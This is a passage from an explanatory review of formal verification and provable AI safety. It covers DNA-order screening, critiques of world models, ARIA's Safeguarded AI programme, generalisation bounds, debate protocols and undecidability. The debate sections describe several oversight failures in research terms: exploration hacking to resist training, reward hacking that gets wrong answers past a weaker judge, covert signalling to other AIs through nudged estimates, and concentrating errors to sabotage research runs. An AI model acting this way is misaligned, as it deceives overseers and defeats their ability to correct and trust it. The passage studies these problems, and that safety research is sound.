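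Making *R* larger helps only up to a point. Suppose the list of pathogens contains a billion letters and the program looks for matching stretches of 12. DNA has four letters, so there are only 4¹², or about 17 million, such stretches. Nearly all of them would appear somewhere on the list, and the machine would refuse almost every order. With stretches of 50 letters, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, so chance matches would almost never occur, although harmless relatives of a pathogen would still match.

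An attacker might also split an order into harmless-looking pieces. The formal definition can handle this on one machine, because a policy takes the whole history of orders as its input. It can't account for pieces ordered from another company unless the companies share records and the world model includes those records.

The word "harmful" in step 1 also needs a definition, and the paper offers a causal one as a starting point. Each outcome has a value from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default value that people consider normal. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better one. With a default of 0.9, making a virus causes harm if it leads to an outcome of 0.1 and refusing would have led to 0.9. Much of the moral disagreement about harm becomes disagreement about where to set the default. For example, suppose refusing a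 vaccine order leads to 0.5 and filling it would have led to 0.9. Refusing causes harm if the default is 0.9, but not if people set it at 0.5 because patients normally have no vaccine.

Elsewhere Dalrymple and colleagues describe a smaller goal, machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", as an easy early success. This is much more plausible because it needs no theory of disease, though it does need a list of the pathogens, reliable software and tamper-proof hardware.

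### Proofs about symbols and events in the world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of the framework and of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals. Like Smith in 1985, he objected that a proof is about symbols, and he added that nobody has ever proved how an engineered object will behave in the physical world.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the design of the landing computer. The tool explores every state a design can reach, but its proofs did not cover the parachute, the dust or a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis in which about half of all Mars missions had failed and software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

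That is a worthwhile improvement for an expensive spacecraft, but it doesn't guarantee a safe landing. Similarly, engineers use formal methods on parts of self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash, even though such a proof would be very valuable.

The overheating machine shows how a small omission from the world model can make a certificate unreliable, even when its proof is valid. The proof of a one-in-a-million risk assumed that the temperature could fall without limit, but a real machine can't cool below the temperature of the room. If the room is 20 degrees below the danger point, the temperature will hover near that floor, and each small rise could continue to the danger point. With a one-in-three chance of a rise each minute, the machine will overheat about once every 12 years on average.

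Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and make three replies. One is that a world model can include doubt about itself. If the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

> (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

The doubt compounds over a long run, so the paper suggests approving a system for a limited time and watching for observations that contradict the model. A monitor on the overheating machine could detect that the temperature never fell below a certain point and hand control to a simpler backup. This is sensible, but somebody still has to justify the value of *ε*, and the main evidence would come from testing.

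Another reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity must itself be able to predict the world, so good enough models must exist. This reply seems weaker, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might propose.

The paper's remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct and important. A reviewer could have asked the overheating machine's engineers about room temperature because the assumption was written down. But testing relies on different beliefs, since a test in a real room includes the effect of the room's temperature whether or not anyone thought of it.

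Steve Omohundro argued in response to Dickson that physics already has complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. Other participants replied that engineers still have to measure how materials behave, since nobody can calculate the details of how water freezes from particle physics alone. One participant who defended Omohundro on the physics still thought the sceptics were probably right about verification.

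Omohundro's better answer was that engineers can design new systems so that a proof is possible, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. A mechanical interlock that cannot close while a door is open is far easier to reason about than a camera that watches for people. When someone asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was concentrating on infrastructure: software without security holes, sound cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. His questioner pointed out that a hostile AI could act outside that infrastructure, or build its own. Dickson also expected verified code to be valuable in places like power plants, so he and Omohundro are fairly close on this aim. But it is much narrower than the claim that proof could counter every catastrophic risk from AI.

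### Biology and the data it would need

Dickson's next two objections apply mainly to living things. He argued that to know exactly what a new virus would do, someone would have to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated.

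Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's state at the start. Scientists at Google and elsewhere mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain mapped in the same detail would need 1.4 million petabytes. One of the scientists said in 2024 that a full map was unlikely within the next few decades. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem only in a footnote, where they recommend inferring the starting conditions from data and being suitably cautious.

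Nora Ammann, another co-author, replied that a verifier can over-approximate the risk instead of predicting it exactly. For example, it can refuse a sequence that closely resembles smallpox without simulating an infection. This answers the objection about simulation, because if *R* contains every dangerous sequence, the details of how each one causes disease don't matter.

Over-approximating only partly answers the objection about knowledge, because somebody must still have reason to believe that *R* is large enough. The safest choice is to approve only sequences that people already know to be safe. That would suit a laboratory that orders the same few genes every month. It would not work for researchers who design new proteins unless a human expert could approve exceptions, and then the guarantee would depend on the expert. Over-approximating is therefore least restrictive in routine work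 and most restrictive in the research that people most want AI to speed up.

It isn't clear what a useful over-approximation would be for persuasion and misinformation. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and that a chatbot's developer can't know where a user will post an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree. They say that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would need a less detailed one, but it would also require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs from its neural network.

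Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He accepted that it would get better at finding proofs, but expected the modelling problems to remain unsolved until AI was well beyond human experts, who had already spent decades on them. He was right that these are separate problems. Faster proof search makes step 4 of the DNA example easier but doesn't help with step 2. But AI could be useful in step 2 without matching the whole field of biology. It could propose members of *D* that lie outside *R*, and each one it found would expose a gap in the list before an attacker did.

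### Systems that nobody has specified

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and helps maintain a widely used software-testing tool, has argued that formal verification is overrated for AI safety. He is familiar with the work he criticises, and Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper. His argument is about the gap between what people can specify and model and what they need to be true. Proofs are very good at ruling out failures that someone has described, but serious failures are often ones that nobody described.

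Side channels are a standard illustration from computer security. Suppose a program provably accepts only the correct password, but compares the letters one by one and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right, so an attacker with a precise clock can find an eight-letter password one letter at a time. With 26 possible letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 200 billion. The theorem is true, but it doesn't cover timing. An engineer who thought of the attack could add time to the model and prove that every comparison takes equally long, but an attacker might then measure the computer's power use instead.

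Mike Dodds, a verification researcher at the company Galois, argues from experience with ordinary software that most real systems have no specification. A sorting program is unusual because two short conditions cover everything that matters. A payroll system has to reflect tax law, union agreements, and exceptions added years ago for reasons nobody remembers. The code, including its mistakes, is often the only complete record of what the system should do. Proving such a program correct would first require people to agree on its purpose, which they have never had to do.

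The usual reply to both critics is to prove something narrower. You can prove that a payroll system never writes outside its own memory without fully specifying the system, and that proof alone would rule out a common type of attack. Dalrymple and colleagues list several such properties, for example that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that an AI chip works only in a certain place or until a certain date.

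They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, no one can define mathematically what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anything" is fairly simple to express in terms of positions and speeds. Proving it still requires some assumption about how often the camera fails.

Existing code can sometimes serve as the specification. When programmers translate a program from the language C into Rust, which prevents many memory errors, they can try to prove that the new version gives the same results as the old one, without having to say what the program is for. But the new version will also reproduce the old one's mistakes, except for any that the programmers explicitly rule out.

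These replies work well when the danger is to the system itself, but much less well when the system endangers something else, which is what most worries about powerful AI are about. In the discussion of Dickson's criticism, a participant who strongly favours programs that carry their own proofs gave the example of an ordinary database on the internet with an undiscovered bug that an innocent series of requests might trigger. To prove that a new program will never trigger such a bug, someone would have to describe every way in which every other system can fail. The alternative is to prove that the program sends no requests at all, which would make it safe but useless.

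### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024, initially under David Dalrymple, and is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan had three branches. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. Other teams would demonstrate the results by applying them to energy networks, clinical trials and similar problems. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

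Some application projects started in 2025. In one, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker planned to calculate guarantees for AI that manages business processes, using PRISM, a program that works out the probabilities of events in a mathematical model (University of Oxford, 2025).

ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that the competition would more likely than not have ended without a winner.

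ARIA also dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general chat service. This made sense only if the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved that hypothesis false. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally capable AI without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

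The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, starting with computer security. Its £20 million call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers three to six "blue teams" roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million each. The teams are to build important security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do much of the proving. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

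The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a system for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and both teams' results then help set the next target. The red team can watch the whole development process, so it knows far more than most attackers would. A successful attack should be the most informative result, because it will show whether the fault lay in the specification, the list of expected attacks, or an assumption about the underlying equipment. ARIA lists all three as ways a verified system can fail, which is close to what Hatfield-Dodds argued.

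ARIA limits its call to what it terms pure cyber attacks, which exploit the behaviour of code through a network or other digital connection. This excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, misconfigured systems, tampered supply chains or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyber attacks, so even complete success would leave more than half of the damage to other defences.

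The lack of specifications remains a difficulty. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general-purpose language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Today's models are considerably stronger, but the benchmark gave them a formal specification for every task, so it did not test whether they could write one. Ammann expects people to turn their attention to specifications as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme funds some tools that find surprising cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. The thesis also lists an unsolved problem, raised by Dickson, of how an outsider can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

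Results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects on subjects such as certificates of the kind that bounded the overheating machine's risk. Several have closed, including one led by Kosoy. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a project, published a paper on combining stability certificates for the parts of a system. If engineers can do this reliably, they will be able to verify a power grid piece by piece instead of all at once. On the applied side, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. This is useful preparation for an AI that runs a supply chain under a guarantee, but the team hasn't built one yet.

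ARIA attributes its changes of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to criticism of the framework, but the changes have moved the programme towards the problems where Dickson thought formal verification worked best. The world model for a firewall consists mainly of programs and messages, which engineers can describe exactly, whereas a clinical trial involves patients, whom they can't. The programme will therefore provide more evidence on whether AI can make verified software cheap than on whether anyone can model the world well enough to contain a powerful AI. Even the first question will take time to answer, since in early December 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was still inviting blue teams to apply and had not named the winners.

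## Proofs about training and oversight methods

Kosoy's regret bounds apply to idealised agents, but a theorem can also describe a procedure that developers run. Such a theorem applies to any model the procedure produces, so nobody has to analyse the model's billions of weights. Learning theory provides bounds on how much worse a model can do on new examples than it did in training. Oversight research is about whether training rewards the right behaviour at all when the model is more capable than the people who grade it.

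### How many examples a guarantee needs

The simple error bound (ln *N* + 3)/*n* also shows how much data a guarantee needs. In the bound's general form, training picks a rule from a finite set *H* of candidates, called hypotheses, and the chosen rule gets all *m* examples right. We want its true error rate to be at most *ε*, except with a small probability *δ*.

1. A rule with a true error rate above *ε* gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − *ε*.
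2. It gets all *m* right with probability less than (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is at most *e*^(−*εm*).
3. There are at most |*H*| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets a perfect score is at most |*H*| × *e*^(−*εm*).
4. That chance is no more than *δ* if

> *m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln|*H*| is about 11 billion, so an error rate of 1% takes about 1.1 trillion examples. Increasing confidence by reducing *δ* from 5% to one in a billion adds fewer than 2,000 examples.

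Developers train large models on trillions of pieces of text, but neighbouring words are not independent examples, and no model predicts text without mistakes. A similar formula that allows for mistakes in training needs about 55 trillion independent examples to limit the gap between the training error and the true error to one percentage point.

Most progress has come from replacing the number of weights with the length of the model's description after compression. There are at most 2ᴸ different files of *L* bits, so a model that fits into a short file has few rivals that could have got a good score by luck. For errors that count as 0 or 1, the gap is at most

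> √((*L* × ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples. Someone must fix the method of compression before seeing the data, but the training procedure can be anything. If a developer can describe a change to an existing model in 800 bits and has 100,000 examples, the gap is at most about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including ones with nearly a billion weights. "Non-vacuous" is a low bar. It means only that the bound rules out something, such as a model that does no better than guessing. The bounds required such severe compression that the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted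 individual pieces of text instead of whole documents, even though the pieces depend on each other. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights and was in use.

Bigger models can even have better bounds. *Requential Coding* (2026) trained models of different sizes on two billion pieces of text each and found that both the guaranteed error and the measured error fell as the models grew. Other work covers later stages of training, where the change to the model is smaller and easier to compress. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives bounds for models that learn from automatically checked answers, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives them for models that grade other models' work.

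Testing a model on held-out data usually gives a tighter limit on its error rate than a generalisation bound does. By the rule of three, if a finished model of any size makes no mistakes on 300 fresh examples, its error rate is at most 1%, with about 95% confidence. Generalisation bounds are more valuable for explaining why a network with enough weights to memorise its training data still works on new examples.

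They also bound only the average error over the training distribution. A model with a guaranteed error rate of 1% could fail on every input of some type that makes up 1% of the data. Like a test result, the guarantee doesn't cover distribution shift or inputs chosen by an attacker.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A learning-theory bound does not establish that the ratings used in training are correct. If human raters reward convincing falsehoods, a model that provably matches their ratings will produce them. Raters become more likely to make this mistake as models learn to do work that the raters can't follow.

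*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other before a human judge. One AI, Alice, gives an answer, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. In one example, Alice suggests a holiday in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle that last point without fully comparing the two places.

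The main theorem of "AI Safety via Debate" is that, with perfect play, debate before an efficient judge can answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. It includes many questions the judge could never answer alone, such as how many primes lie in an enormous range.

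Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million.

1. Alice states how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and Bob points to it.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way.
4. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

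For all numbers of up to 100 digits, this takes only about 330 rounds. The general proof is similar. A standard result turns any PSPACE question into a game with alternating moves that Alice can win exactly when the answer is yes. The judge only has to score the final position.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob would need to know the right figure for 100-digit numbers to point to the wrong one, and no real computer could work it out by counting. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They say debate's usefulness depends on a separate claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments can establish whether this is true in a given setting.

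### Flaws that neither debater can find

Experiments with human debaters soon revealed a type of lie that is very hard to refute, called an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that it contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, gave an example from cryptography. Let *x* be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows both debaters that *x* is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can be sure of picking a false claim at every round only if he factors *x*, which is infeasible. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim, and Alice will win.

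*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this by making Alice write out her whole argument, step by step. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To argue that *x* is prime by ruling out factors, Alice would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform. The paper proves that an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, and wins even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

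In one version of the theorem, human judges can disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice loses if her estimate was too far off. The proof assumes that small errors in such estimates have a limited effect on the conclusion. If no estimate is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* points.

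The number of judgements then grows with *K*², but not with the length of the argument. A number that doesn't grow with length can still be impractically large. With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step needs about 20 million votes even when *K* is 1, though proofs like this often leave a lot of room for improvement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this version in Lean, with somewhat different constants, and advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt.

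The bigger limitation is that a person must be able, in principle, to check the complete written argument. The theorem doesn't apply when an AI reaches a correct conclusion but can't write out its reasoning in checkable steps.

### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts but changes Bob's job. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, and a human decides the last round. Alice's reward in each round depends on how inconsistent Bob's estimates are and on whether she named the right direction.

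Suppose one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't exploit the flaw because she can't find it either. Whichever sub-claim she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point.

The theorem shows that an honest Alice can win if she can answer all the sub-claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. It also shows that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. An unstable but correct argument therefore loses, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

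A lower value of *ρ* means a more stable argument. If two thirds of the studies support a drug, and the conclusion depends on the majority, *ρ* is 4. If an argument has 100 steps and fails when any one of them is wrong, *ρ* is 100. Mathematical proofs usually fail when any step is wrong, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

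"Not much more computing power" also understates how much Bob may need. The bound on his work grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim, so ten sub-claims multiply it by about a billion. The proof builds Bob through a series of corrections that require the true answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, which training has to do.

An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. Mistakes like this are a reason to check such proofs by machine before anyone relies on them for safety.

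The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since found a simpler set of rules, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice says which of her sub-claims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too unstable or picks one sub-claim at random to pursue. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of studies support a drug, when at most half do. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies as supportive, so if Bob picks at random from the studies she called supportive, he picks one she misdescribed at least a quarter of the time.

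If the argument has *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. For *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is about one in 1,000, so Bob would need about 3,000 debates to catch a false answer with 95% confidence. Checking every branch could take billions of judgements if each claim depended on 99 studies.

This guarantee holds for each question, while the 2025 theorem covers only the average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside, so better rules alone won't solve the problem of unstable arguments.

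All of these theorems assume that a liar faces an honest opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions that assumption and shows that one AI can sometimes prove its answer to a weaker verifier without an opponent. Its main case requires that a small share of wrong human judgements can't change the result, so that the verifier can check just a sample of the judgements. Unlike debate, it also requires an exact description of the whole calculation in advance.

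A debater can misuse a debate even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that the 2023 rules accept estimates that are slightly off, so Alice can nudge hers up or down to convey something unrelated to the question. Each nudge carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater could win honestly and still influence the judge's other beliefs, or perhaps signal to another AI that reads the transcript.

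### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what such an argument would need if a developer trained an AI by debate. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company, where the main danger is that the AI sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

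| Claim | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game almost as well as possible | Rewards have stopped rising, and the AI has tried enough strategies | Nobody knows how to guarantee the second part |
| Playing that well means giving few wrong answers | A theorem about the rules of debate | It assumes stable arguments and good human judgement |
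| The error rate stays low in use | Training continues while the AI works | Updates must come often enough |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | The AI works in an isolated data centre that staff regularly reset | This fails where a single error could be catastrophic |

Buhl and colleagues call this an asymptotic guarantee. The theorem describes where training leads if it gets close enough to perfect play, and evidence has to show that it did. A flat reward curve is not enough, because training can get stuck before that point. The AI might also deliberately avoid strategies that training would reinforce, which is called exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a certain good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it.

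One proposed check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't holding back a much better reply. The test is sensible, but an AI that avoided a strategy in the first round of training might also avoid it in the second.

The theorem also compares debate with an impractical ideal, in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. Researchers still have to show that this process would reach the truth. Random human errors should average out over training, but shared biases won't. A debater might also use a word in different senses in two branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice.

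The last claim in the table depends on how errors are spread across runs, as well as on the error rate. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is about one in ten million per run. But an AI that chose when to make errors could concentrate them in a few runs and sabotage one run in ten with the same average error rate. The plan is to try to prevent this by resetting the data centre, so that the AI can't coordinate across runs, and by debating the final research paper repeatedly before anyone uses it.

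Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism, that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases for alignment to justify finished systems, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the debate proposal, because the proposal affects how developers would train the model.

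### Tests of what the theorems assume

No theorem about debate can show that a particular judge is hard to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this experimentally. They trained a model on mathematics problems to satisfy a weaker AI judge, either alone or against a critic. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy fell even as its reward rose. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when the model trained against a critic.

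The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

This worked only when criticisms were limited to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The 150-word limit doesn't follow from the theorems, and a stronger critic might well fool the judge in fewer words.

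*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined when a critic helps without any training, using coding and logic tasks with answers that a program could check. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The theorems, however, rely on many rounds to narrow a large question to a small one, so experiments with one or two replies test them only weakly.

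The results of debate also depend on the judge. The finding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports using human judges, but human time is expensive, and the safety case relies on an AI that imitates human judgement for most of the training. An AI that matches people's opinions before a debate may not revise its judgements when they would.

The assumption about exploration is the least settled. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist later training by limiting what they tried. The team also found that leading models sometimes reason about doing this when they know enough about how they are being trained.

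## What undecidability theorems rule out

Undecidability theorems set limits on verification, but they don't show that verifying advanced AI is impossible. A trained model is a program, and no algorithm can establish interesting facts about arbitrary programs. People sometimes conclude that trying to prove a trained model safe is hopeless, but that doesn't follow from these two facts.

### Rice's theorem

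Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code, stops if the prediction is "runs forever", and runs forever if the prediction is "stops". The prediction would be wrong either way.

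In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. A behavioural property depends only on the outputs a program gives for each input, not on how someone wrote the code. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is:

> For any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

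"Never outputs a password" is a behavioural property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not, and anyone can check it by counting.

The proof shows that an algorithm for any such property *P* would also solve the halting problem.

1. Take a program that runs forever and outputs nothing, and suppose that it lacks *P*. (If it has *P*, the same argument works for the opposite property.)
2. Choose any program *Q* that has *P*.
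3. To find out whether a program *M* stops on an input *w*, write a new program *N*. Whatever input *N* receives, it first runs *M* on *w*, discards the result, and then runs *Q* on its own input.
4. If *M* stops, *N* behaves exactly like *Q* and has *P*. If *M* never stops, *N* outputs nothing and lacks *P*.
5. An algorithm that decided *P* for every program could examine *N* and so determine whether *M* stops, which is impossible.

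In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar construction to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reduces their argument to a two-line program that runs another program and then calls an unsafe function. The two-line program is safe if and only if the other program never stops.

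### Confirming violations and confirming safety

Anyone can confirm that a program does something forbidden by running it until it does, but no finite run can show that it never will. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved in November 2026, is that no such number exists. There are no counterexamples below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any ordinary test, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

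A cleverer search doesn't remove this asymmetry. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a loop in which an AI suggests attacks on a program and a checker tries each one. A successful attack proves the program unsafe. If the loop stops after some computable number of attempts, a better AI can find more attacks before then, but any AI will still find none for infinitely many unsafe programs.

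### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem is about a single algorithm that must handle every program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, the proof about insertion sort is valid even though no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program sorts correctly.

Rice's theorem rules out only a verifier that is sound, complete, and certain to give a verdict on every program. Even a developer who has to check whatever model comes out of training does not need such a verifier, because the developer chooses what kind of program to train and can reject any model for which nobody finds a proof. There are several ways to require less of a verifier, and most of the examples in this table come from Pérez-Acle.

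| Way out | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Reject some safe programs | Linux's eBPF verifier admits an extension to the kernel only if it can prove the extension safe | Some safe programs never run |
| Require a proof with each program | Proof-carrying code | Somebody has to find the proofs |
| Restrict what programs can do | A fixed network with inputs of limited length | The system is less general, and checking it may still take too long |
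| Limit the running time | The Ethereum network caps the computation in each transaction | A reliable verdict may take as long as the run |
| Intervene during the run | A monitor blocks the forbidden operation | The program may not finish its task |

### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose restricting AI systems to programs that always halt. They model an AI as a program and assume a judge function that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable for its input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide for every AI whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its inputs are *L* bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply the judge to each output.

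Even if a program always halts, deciding whether it ever outputs something harmful can be impossible when its input length is unlimited. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program for *n* steps, and output something harmful if the other program has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs something harmful would solve the halting problem.

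Even with short inputs, exhaustive checking is rarely feasible. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible images. Verifiers can avoid checking every input by using the network's structure, but Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that verification is NP-hard for simple networks, so probably no method is fast in every case.

The halting problem can arise again when developers run a model in a loop as an agent, because the loop might never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps. They want the number of cases to check to be closer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Checking 2⁸⁰ cases would take two weeks at a billion billion cases a second.

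Melo and colleagues also suggest running the judge on every output and replacing any output it rejects with an approved reply. This guarantees approved outputs without any analysis of the network, but only if someone can write the judge, which is the hard part. A halting guarantee and bounded inputs make alignment decidable, but Melo and colleagues accept that this doesn't make any system aligned, a distinction that is easy to miss from the paper's title.

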